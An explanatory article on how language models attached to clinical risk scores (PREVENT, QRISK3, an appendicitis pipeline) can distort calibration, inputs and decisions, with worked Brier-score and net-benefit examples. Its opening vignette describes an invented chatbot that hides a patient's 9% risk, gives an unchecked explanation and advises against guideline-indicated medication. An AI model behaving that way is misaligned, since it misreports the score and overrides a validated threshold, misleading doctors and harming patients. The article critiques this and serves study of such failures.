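# What goes wrong when language models explain or override validated risk scores

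## What is a validated risk score, and what do language models do with it?

A risk score is the probability of a defined event, such as a heart attack within ten years or a loan default within two years, that a statistical or machine-learning model calculates from facts about one case. Hospitals, lenders and public agencies use these scores to decide whom to treat, whom to refuse and whom to look at more closely. Developers have recently begun to connect large language models to these risk models, so that users can ask for a score in ordinary sentences and get an explanation with it. Much of the published work is medical, and heart disease is a common example.

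Ruth, an invented patient, is 61, has a blood pressure of 134/84 and has never had a heart attack or stroke. Her clinic uses the PREVENT equations, American Heart Association formulas that estimate cardiovascular risk from age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and a few other facts. They put her ten-year risk at 9%. The American Heart Association's *Use of Risk Assessment to Guide Decision-Making for Blood Pressure Management* (2025) sets the threshold for starting medication at 7.5% for people with blood pressure as mildly raised as Ruth's, so her doctor should offer her medication.

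A doctor might instead use the equations through a chatbot. It reads Ruth's notes and fills in the inputs, including a smoking status that the notes give only as "stopped in spring". The equations return 0.09, and the chatbot writes that Ruth's risk is somewhat raised. When the doctor asks why, it answers that her blood pressure is the main cause. It adds that six months of diet and exercise would be a reasonable first step before tablets, since Ruth walks every day. These replies read naturally, but they omit the 9% figure, give a reason that nobody has checked against the equations, and offer advice that conflicts with the threshold.

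### What the 9% means

A risk score of 9% describes a group. Of 100 people who get that score, about nine should have a cardiovascular event within ten years. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. Discrimination is how well the scores rank people who have the event above people who do not. Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

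Validating a model for a stated population and use means checking its scores against observed outcomes in people whose data were not used to build it. Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024) did this in *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, using data representing 172.9 million people in the United States. They found that PREVENT had better discrimination and calibration than the older Pooled Cohort Equations. However, they counted only deaths, while Ruth's 7.5% threshold applies to all cardiovascular disease, fatal or not.

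A model can rank perfectly and still be badly calibrated. In this invented example, model B simply divides model A's output by 20.

| Person | Event within ten years | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | no | 4% | 0.2% |
| 3 | no | 6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | yes | 92% | 4.6% |
| 5 | yes | 96% | 4.8% |
| Average (observed: 40%) | | 40% | 2% |
| AUROC | | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Treated at a 7.5% threshold | | 4 and 5 | nobody |

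Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same even though calibration gets worse. (Five people are far too few to judge calibration properly; a suggested minimum is 200 with the event and 200 without.) The same problem occurs with real models, though less starkly. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a comparison of two British heart-risk models on 2 million patients. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and good calibration; a version of the Framingham model had an AUROC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At a 20% threshold, QRISK2 flagged 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the Framingham model, despite its slightly higher AUROC, flagged 206, almost twice as many.

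### Three further measures

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Ruth's 9% contributes 0.008 if she stays well and 0.83 if she does not. The score has to be compared with a baseline, because where 9% of people have the event, predicting 9% for everybody already scores 0.082. In the table above, model B scores 0.363, which is worse than the 0.24 from predicting 40% for all five people.

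The calibration intercept and slope come from fitting a line between predictions and outcomes on the log-odds scale:

log-odds(event) = *a* + *b* × log-odds(predicted risk)

The slope *b* should be 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme at both ends. The intercept *a*, estimated with *b* held at 1, should be 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk on average. One coronary disease model that Van Calster and McLernon's group discuss had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on patients in Innsbruck. An intercept of −1.04 alone would mean that Ruth's true risk was about 3.4% rather than 9%, well below the threshold for treatment.

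Net benefit measures the quality of decisions based on the probabilities. It is the share of patients rightly treated minus the share wrongly treated, with each wrong treatment weighted by the odds at the threshold, *t*/(1 − *t*). At Ruth's threshold of 7.5%, the weight is 0.081, so it is acceptable to treat about 12 people who would have stayed well in order to treat one who would not have.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through a case with ADNEX, a model for predicting before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, a 10% threshold correctly flagged 414 and wrongly flagged 164, for a net benefit of 414/894 − (164/894 × 1/9) = 0.44. Under the interpretation in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg,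 2019), this is equivalent to finding 44 cancers per 100 women with no false alarms. Giving every woman advanced surgery would have a net benefit of 0.43 on the same data, and the model's AUROC of 0.91 does not show that the difference at this threshold is so small.

### Why developers attach a language model

Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025), in *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, listed eleven questions a clinician might have about a risk score, including which patients it suits, how its developers tested it, what drove a patient's result and how that result would change if her blood pressure fell. By their count, existing interfaces such as online calculators answered only one, the patient's risk. The researchers connected GPT-4 to QRISK3 (the successor to QRISK2), the paper describing it and the British guideline. The connected system answered 126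 of 127 test questions correctly, compared with 56 for GPT-4 alone.

Part of that gap was inevitable, because 30 of the questions required running the score or explaining its output, which GPT-4 alone could not do. On the other 97 questions, the system with the guideline attached still got 96 right, while GPT-4 alone got 56. GPT-4's training data ended in April 2023, and it gave the minimum age for scoring as 40, although the guideline had lowered it to 25 that May. The system with the guideline attached got the age right. These results are decent evidence that a language model answers better when given the relevant documents. They are weaker evidence about how it would perform in clinics, because the researchers wrote the questions themselves, barely tested badly posed ones, and had not yet run a study with clinicians.

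Another motive is that doctors can't use a calculator they don't know exists. In *AgentMD*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model build 2,164 calculators from the abstracts of medical papers and then pick the right one for a case. In a random sample of 50 of these calculators, about 96% had no online version. On 350 multiple-choice questions, the system scored 87.7%, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4 without the calculators.

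In all these designs, the language model leaves the arithmetic to other software, which reduces errors. Goodell and colleagues cut wrong answers on clinical calculations from 64% to 4.8% by giving GPT-based systems purpose-built calculators, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* Letting the model write its own code is almost as accurate. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) gave a mid-sized open model the correct formula and inputs for 440 cases. The model got 91.5% right when it did the arithmetic itself and 98.6% when it wrote a program, while a hand-written library got all of them right. Stronger models would probably narrow the difference.

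One could also ask a language model for the probability directly instead of using a risk model. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of four fast models that return a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. The models did well at extracting stated facts from reports. At classifying genetic variants, where a points-based rule already exists, the best of the four was right 73% of the time, compared with 95% for the rule. Slower models that write out their answers did three to five percentage points better on average across a subset of the tasks, which would not be enough to close that gap.

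### Four roles, and what each can damage

The chatbot in Ruth's clinic did four separate jobs, and they go wrong in separate ways.

When a language model supplies a calculator's inputs, its mistakes can make the score wrong. Kumar, Seifi and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators*, connected GPT-4o to eleven tested calculators and raised the share of fully correct responses from about 62% to 86.4%. When users typed in full sentences, no wrong results remained. When they typed in medical shorthand, 2.4% of queries still produced a wrong result, and in every such case the calculator had calculated correctly from values that the language model had misassigned. Jin and colleagues' system made a related error on real emergency notes, where it made wrong assumptions about missing values. If the chatbot enters Ruth as a non-smoker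 because she stopped in spring, the equations may correctly calculate a risk from the wrong smoking status.

When a language model puts the score into words, the reader may not learn the number, even if it remains unchanged in the record. The doctor cannot compare "somewhat raised" with 7.5%, and Ruth may take the phrase to mean 2% or 30%.

When a language model explains a risk score, the reasons it gives may be false. The usual method for tracing a score back to its inputs, SHAP, gives each input a number, called a feature attribution, for how far it pushed that score up or down. Imrie and colleagues applied SHAP to a machine-learning heart-risk model, and it attributed one woman's 4.2% risk mainly to her age and family history. A language model can put those numbers into sentences, or it can write a plausible medical story without them, and the two may look alike. An explanation is faithful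 to the degree that it reports what actually produced the output. When GPT-4 was asked to list from memory the facts QRISK3 uses, it left out at least one in all ten attempts, and in nine it invented some, such as asthma. An unfaithful explanation can also hide mistakes. If a mistyped cholesterol value produced Ruth's 9%, an explanation that focuses on her blood pressure draws the doctor's attention away from the error.

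An override changes the score or the action that the score would have triggered. The chatbot could lower Ruth's 9% to 6% because she walks or, as it did, keep the 9% and advise against tablets. Adjusting a score can be appropriate, and American guidance on statins tells clinicians to do it. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, summarise the 2026 guideline's sequence as calculate, personalize, reclassify. Clinicians can move a patient up or down based on family history, certain blood markers and a scan for calcium in the coronary arteries. But researchers validated the score that produced the 9%, not a reduction to 6%. Sensible-looking changes can worsen calibration across many patients, and they make it less clear who is responsible for the result.

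Developers often give several of these jobs to one model. In Liu, Wu and colleagues' *RiskAgent* (2025), a model with 8 billion parameters chooses among 387 risk tools, fills in the inputs, interprets the output and reviews its own work. A mistake in reading the notes can pass through all four steps because the same model, with the same weaknesses, does the review.

### What a validation covers

In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that a validation study only shows how a model performs in one setting at one time. One of their convincing examples is EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011, it ranked patients by risk about equally well throughout, but its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.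 The word "validated" can still suggest a permanent property of a formula, and *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that people can even mistake it for approval for clinical use.

Using a score in a different population does similar harm. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* reports that the PREVENT equations underestimated ten-year risk by 29.4% among men in a Chinese cohort. The Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated it by 34.9% in the same men, although the two scores had almost the same discrimination.

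How a score is used matters too, because a threshold applies only to the score it was set for. PREVENT has a second output, for heart attack and stroke only, and its risk estimates are 40–50% lower than those from the Pooled Cohort Equations, according to the American Heart Association's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026). The new statin thresholds are correspondingly low, with treatment reasonable from 3% and recommended from 5%. Ruth therefore has two PREVENT scores with different thresholds, and a chatbot that compares one score with the other's threshold gives bad advice even if its arithmetic is correct. Old formulas also remain in use. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues flagged 16 of the 55 calculators in a standard benchmark for concerns about version, use or coefficients, and they recommend treating the formula's version as an explicit input.

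A language model most directly changes how the inputs to a risk score are produced. In the ovarian tumour research, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20% across clinicians, partly because some asked more thoroughly than others. Van Calster and Steyerberg's group add that better measurements than those used to build a model can make its predictions worse. If a language model searches Ruth's whole record and finds a diagnosis that a busy doctor would have missed, it supplies a different kind of input from the one behind the original coefficients. That input may well be more accurate about Ruth, but her 9% risk estimate could still be wrong.

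Most tests of these chatbots cannot detect that. Liu and colleagues generated their benchmark answers from the same calculators that their system consults, and every correct answer in the benchmark that Ocampo Osorio and colleagues used is also a calculator's output. Such tests measure whether the language model reproduces the calculator's number. Jin and colleagues also compared their calculators with actual deaths in hospital. Of the 604 calculators they could check, 113 ranked patients better than GPT-4 did unaided. Many of the 604 were probably never meant to predict death in hospital, so the comparison is rough, and it covers only ranking. None of these tests checked calibration, which would mean finding out whether nine in 100 people like Ruth have the event when a language model has filled in the form.

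## What happens to calibration when a later step changes the score?

Suppose the chatbot in Ruth's clinic lowers her 9% to 6% because she walks every day. We can't tell from Ruth alone whether 6% is more accurate, because she will either have a cardiovascular event within ten years or not. But a few lines of algebra show how such changes affect the Brier score across many patients.

### What a change costs and what it can gain

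Let *p* be the risk score, *Y* the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none) and *a* the language model's adjustment, so that the doctor sees *p* + *a*. For one patient, the squared error after the change is

(*Y* − *p* − *a*)² = (*Y* − *p*)² + *a*² − 2*a*(*Y* − *p*)

Averaging over all patients, and writing E[ ] for the average, gives

new Brier score = old Brier score + E[*a*²] − 2E[*a*(*Y* − *p*)]

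The term E[*a*²] adds to the squared error whenever a score is changed. It grows with the square of the change, so moving one patient by 20 points adds as much as moving four patients by 10 points each. The last term reduces the error when the language model tends to raise the scores of people who have more events than their scores imply and to lower the scores of people who have fewer. An adjustment therefore helps only if 2E[*a*(*Y* − *p*)] exceeds E[*a*²].

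When everyone in a group has the same score and gets the same shift, the shift improves the Brier score only if the group's real event rate is closer to the new number than to the old one. Lowering 9% to 6%, for example, improves it only if fewer than 7.5% of daily walkers with a score of 9% have an event. That could be true, since the PREVENT equations don't include exercise. But they do include blood pressure and cholesterol, and Ruth's may already reflect much of the benefit of walking.

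Suppose *p* is calibrated and *a* depends only on *p* or on chance. For example, the chatbot might subtract one percentage point from every score above 8%, or give different answers on different runs. Among people who score 9%, 9% have the event, and neither kind of change singles out people with a different rate, so the last term is zero and every change adds error. Random variation with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points adds 0.05², or 0.0025.

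A score is perfectly calibrated if, and only if, no relabelling of its values lowers the expected loss. Foster and Vohra proved a version of this in 1998, and *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) states it in both directions. The result holds for the Brier score and every other strictly proper loss, meaning a penalty that is lowest on average only when the forecaster gives the true probability.

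A language model can also improve a miscalibrated score without knowing anything about the patients, so better calibration alone is not evidence of clinical insight. EuroSCORE, for example, came to predict more than twice the observed mortality, so a chatbot that halved every score without reading any notes would have brought the average much closer to the observed rate. Gains of this kind can be large. In *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026), recalibrating an appendicitis model cut its Brier score from 0.118 to 0.046 without changing how it ranked patients.

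### An override of 200 patients in 1,000

In this invented example, a risk model gives each of 1,000 patients a score of 10%, and 100 of them have the event. The score is calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.090. A language model then reads the notes and raises 200 patients to 30%. This adds 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008 to the Brier score whichever patients it picks, and subtracts an amount that depends on how many of the 200 have the event.

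| Events among the 200 flagged | Events among the other 800 | Brier score after the override | Brier score if both groups carried their observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (10%) | 80 (10%) | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| 40 (20%) | 60 (7.5%) | 0.090 | 0.0875 |
| 60 (30%) | 40 (5%) | 0.082 | 0.080 |

If the flagged patients have events at the same 10% rate as everyone else, the override only adds error. If their rate is 20%, the language model has correctly identified a group at twice the average risk, but the override leaves the Brier score unchanged because 30% is as far above their true rate as the original 10% was below it. Raising their scores to 20% instead would have lowered the Brier score to 0.088.

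If 30% of the flagged patients have events, the language model's number is correct for that group. Those patients account for 60 of the 100 total events, which leaves 40 among the other 800. The event rate for these 800 is therefore 5%, but their records still show 10%. Finding nothing alarming in a patient's notes is also information about risk, and an override that edits only the flagged patients ignores it. Changing the prediction for the 800 to 5% lowers the Brier score to 0.080. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) defines recalibration in this way, as grouping people who share a prediction and replacing that prediction with the group's observed rate.

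In the example, any rate above 10% among the flagged patients shows that the language model has information the score lacks, but only a rate above 20% justifies the size of its changes. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether a later judgement adds information, and applies it to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The test pairs patients whose inputs to a standard risk score were nearly identical, swaps the doctors' decisions at random within pairs, and checks whether the real decisions fit the outcomes better than the swapped ones. The real decisions fitted better, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. So a worse predictor can still add information to a better one, but passing this test doesn't mean that the doctors should replace the score's number with their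 own.

A second predictor can add more when its mistakes differ from the first's. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measured this with the Brier score and found that image models and human decisions each contained information the other lacked. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that language models' prediction errors were positively correlated with people's, which is less encouraging. Neither result is about a language model adjusting a risk score, where the mistakes could overlap more or less.

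### One-sided overrides

After the override, the average prediction in the example is 14%, although 10% of the patients have the event. If the original scores were right on average, a later step that only raises them or only lowers them makes the average wrong by the size of the average adjustment, here 4 points. A language model told to search for overlooked warning signs would be prone to making predictions too high. One that keeps finding reasons to put off tablets, as Ruth's chatbot did, would make them too low. In the fully corrected version of the example, the changes balance because 200 patients go up by 20 points and 800 go down by 5.

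Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that if a later step has no new information about the outcome, and the score is calibrated both before and after it, each new score must equal the average old score of the people who receive it. The step can therefore average scores together but can't raise them all. For instance, merging equal-sized groups at 5% and 15% into one group at 10% raises the Brier score from 0.0875 to 0.090, but a calibration check alone would miss this loss of accuracy because the merged score is still calibrated.

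### Changes near a treatment threshold

Doctors act when a score crosses a threshold, so many changes to a score don't affect what they do. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that a second opinion has no value for a decision, however much it improves the predictions, if none of the probabilities it could lead to would change the best action.

The 1,000 patients are an example of this at Ruth's treatment threshold of 7.5%. All of them qualify for treatment at 10%, and the flagged 200 still qualify at 30%. The successful override improves the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.082, but it changes nobody's treatment, so net benefit stays at 0.027. The 800 patients whom the language model left alone have a real risk of 5%, which is below the threshold, but they still qualify because they are labelled 10%. Relabelling them as 5% raises net benefit to 0.049.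 *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) makes the general argument that correcting a prediction improves decisions when a group's observed rate and predicted risk are on opposite sides of a threshold.

A change to the score can also improve treatment decisions while worsening the Brier score, or the reverse. For example, a later step might raise a group's predicted risk from 10% to 30%, crossing the treatment threshold. Decisions then improve if the group's real rate is above the threshold, while the Brier score improves if the real rate is above 20%, wherever the threshold is. They move in opposite directions when the real rate is between the threshold and 20%.

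- With a threshold of 15% and a real rate of 18%, the override leads to better treatment but worsens the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.092.
- With a threshold of 25% and a real rate of 22%, the Brier score improves to 0.088 while 200 people get a treatment that, by the threshold's own standard, they shouldn't have.

Shah and Mandal's group looked for the same split in chest X-rays. They used an image model's probabilities for five conditions and the readings of five radiologists, which made 25 pairs of reader and condition. With the threshold at 50%, readings that improved the prediction also tended to improve the decision in all 25 pairs (average correlation 0.48). With the same readers, model and images but a threshold of 83%, the readings had no decision value in 18 pairs, and the correlation was slightly negative in the other seven.

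The researchers chose those thresholds to illustrate their point, so the figures don't show how often second opinions matter in radiology. They also had to estimate decision value from fitted probabilities, and the estimate is sensitive to errors in those probabilities. In simulations where they shifted the fitted log-odds by one unit, their method reported decision value in up to 51% of the cases that had none.

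The theorem about relabelling also has a weakness when decisions depend on a threshold, because it assumes perfect calibration. Suppose half of all patients have an event, and a score gives 49% to every patient who will have one and 51% to every patient who won't. Moving each prediction by one percentage point, to 50%, would make the score perfectly calibrated. But a doctor who treats patients at 50% or above would treat only those who won't have an event, and a later step that swapped the two numbers would correct every decision.

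*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) proves that such cases exist however small the calibration error is, if the error is measured "smoothly", roughly as the distance to the nearest calibrated predictions. In its examples, a relabelling cuts the expected loss from 1, the highest value allowed, to 0. One known remedy is to add a little random noise to each prediction before acting on it, which makes decisions change less abruptly at the threshold, but a clinic seems unlikely to agree to that.

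The position is better for the Brier score and gradual relabellings, where Błasiok and Gopalan's team show that the possible improvement is at most twice the smooth calibration error. Even so, an error of 0.01 allows an improvement of up to 0.02, more than the best override in the 1,000-patient example achieved. For steps that keep the scores in order, *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) offers a condition that is easier to check. Roughly, predicted and observed rates have to agree over ranges of scores, but not at every exact value.

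### Errors that a good average hides

Suppose 30% of the 200 flagged patients have the event, so the override looks perfect. In 100 of them, a doctor has recently recorded a new symptom, and 50 have the event. In the other 100, the same symptom appears only because someone copied an old entry forward, and 10 have the event. For this second group, the language model has tripled a score that was already right. The overall Brier score still improves by 0.008, because a gain of 0.012 from the first group outweighs a loss of 0.004 from the second.

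The original 10% had the same problem, since it averaged over a group at 30% and a group at 5%. A score can be calibrated across everyone who receives it and still be far off for any part of that population. Reich and Vijaykumar use a stricter condition, calibration within groups, which requires the observed rate at each score to match that score within each group. Multicalibration extends this to many groups, which may overlap.

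If a risk model is multicalibrated over a list of patient features, that list limits how much a later step can improve its scores. Suppose kidney disease is on the list and the chatbot raises scores for patients who have it. At each score, those patients already have events at the predicted rate, so E[*a*(*Y* − *p*)] is zero and the change *a* only adds error. *Omnipredictors* (2021) shows that approximate multicalibration carries over to weighted sums of a few listed features, so a chatbot that weighs three or four of them together would do little better. To improve on such a score, the language model has to use something the list leaves out, such as a symptom described only in free text.

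*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) gives an example of an overall success rate that hides failures in a subgroup. It studies a chain of three language-processing steps that find names in news text, link each to a database entry and assign it a type. Kotte used conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers designed to include the right one in a chosen share of cases. With each step tuned separately to 90%, all three succeeded together in 86.5% of cases, but the chain succeeded every time on the easiest four-fifths of cases and only 30% of the time on the hardest fifth. Tuning the steps jointly raised the hardest fifth to 82%. These numbers don't transfer to risk scores, because how often a set contains the right answer is a different property from calibration. Failures may well bunch in the hard cases there too, though, because long, messy notes are hard for every step that reads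 them.

### When two calibrated predictions stay calibrated together

If a risk score and a language model's own probability are both calibrated but differ, any average that gives some weight to each is miscalibrated, as Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts*. In the 1,000-patient example, suppose one calibrated forecast gives everybody 10%, and another gives 30% to the 200 and 5% to the 800. Their simple average gives 20% to people whose real rate is 30%, and 7.5% to people whose real rate is 5%.

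The average is underconfident because each forecaster's caution about what it doesn't know remains after averaging. Its Brier score is still better than the original, at 0.0825 compared with 0.090. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) points out that averaging can also help when the individual forecasts are overconfident. The paper suggests passing the average through a curve fitted to past outcomes, which spreads the predictions out again. In theory, pooling the underlying information would be better still, which here would mean giving the language model's findings to a risk model as inputs and refitting it.

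*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition under which a second step is safe. When two parties, such as a model and a doctor, take turns revising a prediction, each must be "conversation calibrated", meaning that its new number must match the observed rate among cases that share both that number and the other party's previous one. Among patients the risk model put at 10%, 30% of those the language model then raised to 30% must have the event, as must 10% of those it left at 10%. The successful override fails this condition because only 5% of the patients it left at 10% had the event.

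When the condition does hold, E[*a*(*Y* − *p*)] equals E[*a*²], and the identity becomes

new Brier score = old Brier score − E[*a*²]

Every change now lowers the Brier score by the same amount that an uninformed change of that size would raise it. In the fully corrected example, E[*a*²] is 0.2 × 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.010, which equals the drop in the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.080.

Collina and Goel's group also prove that two such parties will come to agree in most cases, and that where they do, their final prediction is more accurate than either party's first one. The proof guarantees agreement within 5 points in 90% of cases only after 4,000 rounds of conversation, though real exchanges might settle much sooner. The group also gives an efficient method for making any predictive model conversation calibrated, whoever it is talking to. But the method learns from outcomes, and in their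 set-up both parties see the outcome of each case before they start the next. That might suit a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within days, but the first complete outcomes for Ruth's score would take ten years to arrive.

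## Does the score stay valid when a language model supplies its inputs?

A language model can also change Ruth's score before the equations run, for instance by entering her as a non-smoker. The resulting lower score looks the same as one calculated from correct inputs. The harm depends on how often the language model gets an input wrong and how many of those errors the surrounding software can catch.

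### From a note to a number

Most of these systems work the same way. A developer writes a schema, which is a fixed list of the fields the risk model needs, with their units and permitted values. The language model reads the note and fills in the fields. Ordinary code then checks the entries, often against a range of plausible values, and the risk model calculates a score from those that pass.

Suppose a ten-year-old boy comes to hospital with stomach pain. His doctor uses the Alvarado score, which adds up points for signs of appendicitis. A total of 7 or more makes appendicitis probable. His pain has moved to the lower right of his abdomen (1 point), he is tender there (2), and he has nausea (1), no appetite (1) and a slight fever (1), which makes 6. A white cell count above 10 billion per litre adds 2. His count this morning was 14.2 billion, so his score is 8.

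| What the language model enters | Range check (3 to 50 allowed) | Alvarado score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it overlooked the result | Nothing to check | Cannot be completed |
| 14,200, the same count per microlitre | Fails, so the value becomes missing | Cannot be completed |
| 7.4, from a visit in March | Passes | 6 |

The 7.4 passes the range check because it is a plausible white cell count, and it was the boy's actual count in March. The check only tests whether a human body could produce the value. Narrowing the range wouldn't help, because it has to include the counts of healthy children. One misread laboratory value therefore lowers the boy's score from 8 to 6, below the threshold, without triggering a warning.

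Language models sometimes take a patient's values from the wrong admission. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, examined how models fail on a benchmark of patient notes and 55 medical calculators. This mistake was one of the three main causes of error when the models had to recall the formulas themselves.

A missing value is at least visible, but many risk models still produce a score without it. XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, learns from its training data which branch to follow when a value is absent. In hospital records, a blood count may be absent because a doctor thought the child was too well to need one, so its absence can suggest low risk. If a language model overlooks a recorded count, XGBoost follows the same branch, even though the child may be very ill.

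### The appendicitis study

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* tests this setup on children with suspected appendicitis. In its system, ClaMPAPP, a small open model (Llama-3.1-8B) fills in 36 fields, a checking step marks implausible entries as missing, and XGBoost calculates the risk. The researchers trained XGBoost on data from 580 children at a hospital in Regensburg, then tested the system on 202 other children from the same hospital and 301 from Düsseldorf.

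Both hospitals had released tables, not notes, so the researchers made the notes themselves. They put each child's data into a fixed template and had Llama rewrite it as a natural-sounding account. They also made a second version of each note with its two halves swapped. On the Regensburg test children, the results were:

| Input to XGBoost | Children | Accuracy | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
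| Original table | 200 | 89.5% | 1 | 20 |
| Fields extracted from notes | 202 | 85.1% | 2 | 28 |
| Fields extracted from swapped notes | 202 | 80.7% | 0 | 39 |

Going through text lowered accuracy by about four percentage points, and swapping the halves lowered it by about four more. The denominators differ by two children, which can't account for more than a point. Nearly all the additional errors are false alarms.

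Some of the loss comes from errors in the notes rather than from the extraction. When the researchers checked 31 rewritten notes against the tables, 21 of about 620 facts were wrong (3.4%), and 17 of the notes contained at least one error. Ten facts were left out, seven contradicted the table, three became vague, and one missing value became a zero. Even perfect extraction would have passed most of these errors on to XGBoost. Llama also rewrote the swapped notes from scratch, so new rewriting errors may explain part of the second drop.

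One printed sample note says a girl has "7.7 white blood cells per microliter", which is too low by a factor of a thousand. A language model that ignores the unit enters 7.7, which passes the range check and is presumably the value in the table. A model that converts the unit correctly gets 0.0077, which the check discards, so the more careful reading loses the count.

Real notes would probably be harder to extract from, because they contain abbreviations, typing errors and old text copied forward. The researchers expect extraction to work better on their synthetic notes than it would on real ones. The 36 fields also include the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows when a child arrives. If XGBoost relied on it, even the 89.5% is too high an estimate for an emergency department.

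### Good ranking, poor probabilities

On the Regensburg notes, the pipeline had a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.982. Its expected calibration error was 0.167, meaning that predicted and observed rates differed by about 17 percentage points on average across ten bands of scores. The calibration line had an intercept of −2.936 and a slope of 1.113, which implies that only about 38% of children with a score of 90% have appendicitis.

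In Düsseldorf, the AUROC fell to 0.804 and the calibration slope was 0.513, so the scores were much too extreme. A score of 90% corresponded to an observed rate of about 74%, and a score of 10% to about 23%. A doctor could still use such scores to decide which child to examine first, but shouldn't give them to parents as probabilities.

The study doesn't show how much of this miscalibration comes from the language model, because it gives no calibration figures for XGBoost working from the original tables. XGBoost can be badly calibrated even when no language model supplies its inputs. Recalibration improved the figures at both hospitals, but the researchers fitted and tested the correction on the same children, so it may work less well for new ones.

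It is also unclear how much the language model reduces accuracy in Düsseldorf. The pipeline's counts there (215 cases found, 15 missed, 28 children correctly cleared and 43 false alarms) are identical to those for LightGBM, another classifier the researchers tried on the tables. XGBoost, which the pipeline is supposed to contain, has different counts, so comparing its results with the pipeline's would reveal little about the language model's effect.

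### Compared with language models diagnosing alone

The researchers also gave the notes to six language models and asked each for a yes-or-no diagnosis. These are the results for four of them:

| System | Regensburg: missed, of 86 | Regensburg: false alarms, of 116 | Düsseldorf: missed, of 230 | Düsseldorf: false alarms, of 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaMPAPP | 2 | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| o3-pro | 7 | 43 | 67 | 16 |
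| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 34 | 78 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 26 | 76 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 47 | 57 | 31 |

The pipeline missed far fewer cases than any of the four, and missed cases matter most in an emergency department. The most informative comparison is Llama, which missed 21 cases in Regensburg when it made the diagnosis and 2 when it only filled in the fields. However, XGBoost was trained on data from 580 local children and the language models were not, so some of the pipeline's advantage may come from local data rather than the division of labour.

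However, the pipeline raised more false alarms than GPT-5.5 in Düsseldorf. It flagged 43 of the 71 children without appendicitis, while GPT-5.5 flagged 10. The language models gave only yes-or-no answers, so it is impossible to tell how many cases they would have missed at the pipeline's false-alarm rate.

With the note halves swapped, GPT-5.5 had higher accuracy in Düsseldorf than the pipeline (79.7% against 76.4%), but it missed 41 cases of appendicitis, while the pipeline missed 17. A system that diagnosed appendicitis in every child would also have been 76.4% accurate, because 230 of the 301 children had it. Swapping had no consistent effect on the language models. It lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 74.8% to 62.4% in Regensburg and raised it from 70.8% to 79.7% in Düsseldorf.

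### Calculating a score or calling a calculator

A language model can calculate a published score itself, or it can extract the inputs and leave the rest to a calculator. In 2023, ChatGPT's own estimates of the Pooled Cohort Equations score were consistently too low and changed from one run to the next. Newer models extract the inputs very well but are still weak at the calculation.

In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 30 invented clinic notes and asked for a risk category and SCORE2, a European ten-year risk score. The models extracted the main risk factors almost perfectly. For the 20 notes where SCORE2 applied, their agreement with a panel of cardiologists on the risk category ranged from 0.15 to 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers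 used a spreadsheet to apply the published formula to each model's extracted values, agreement rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for every model.

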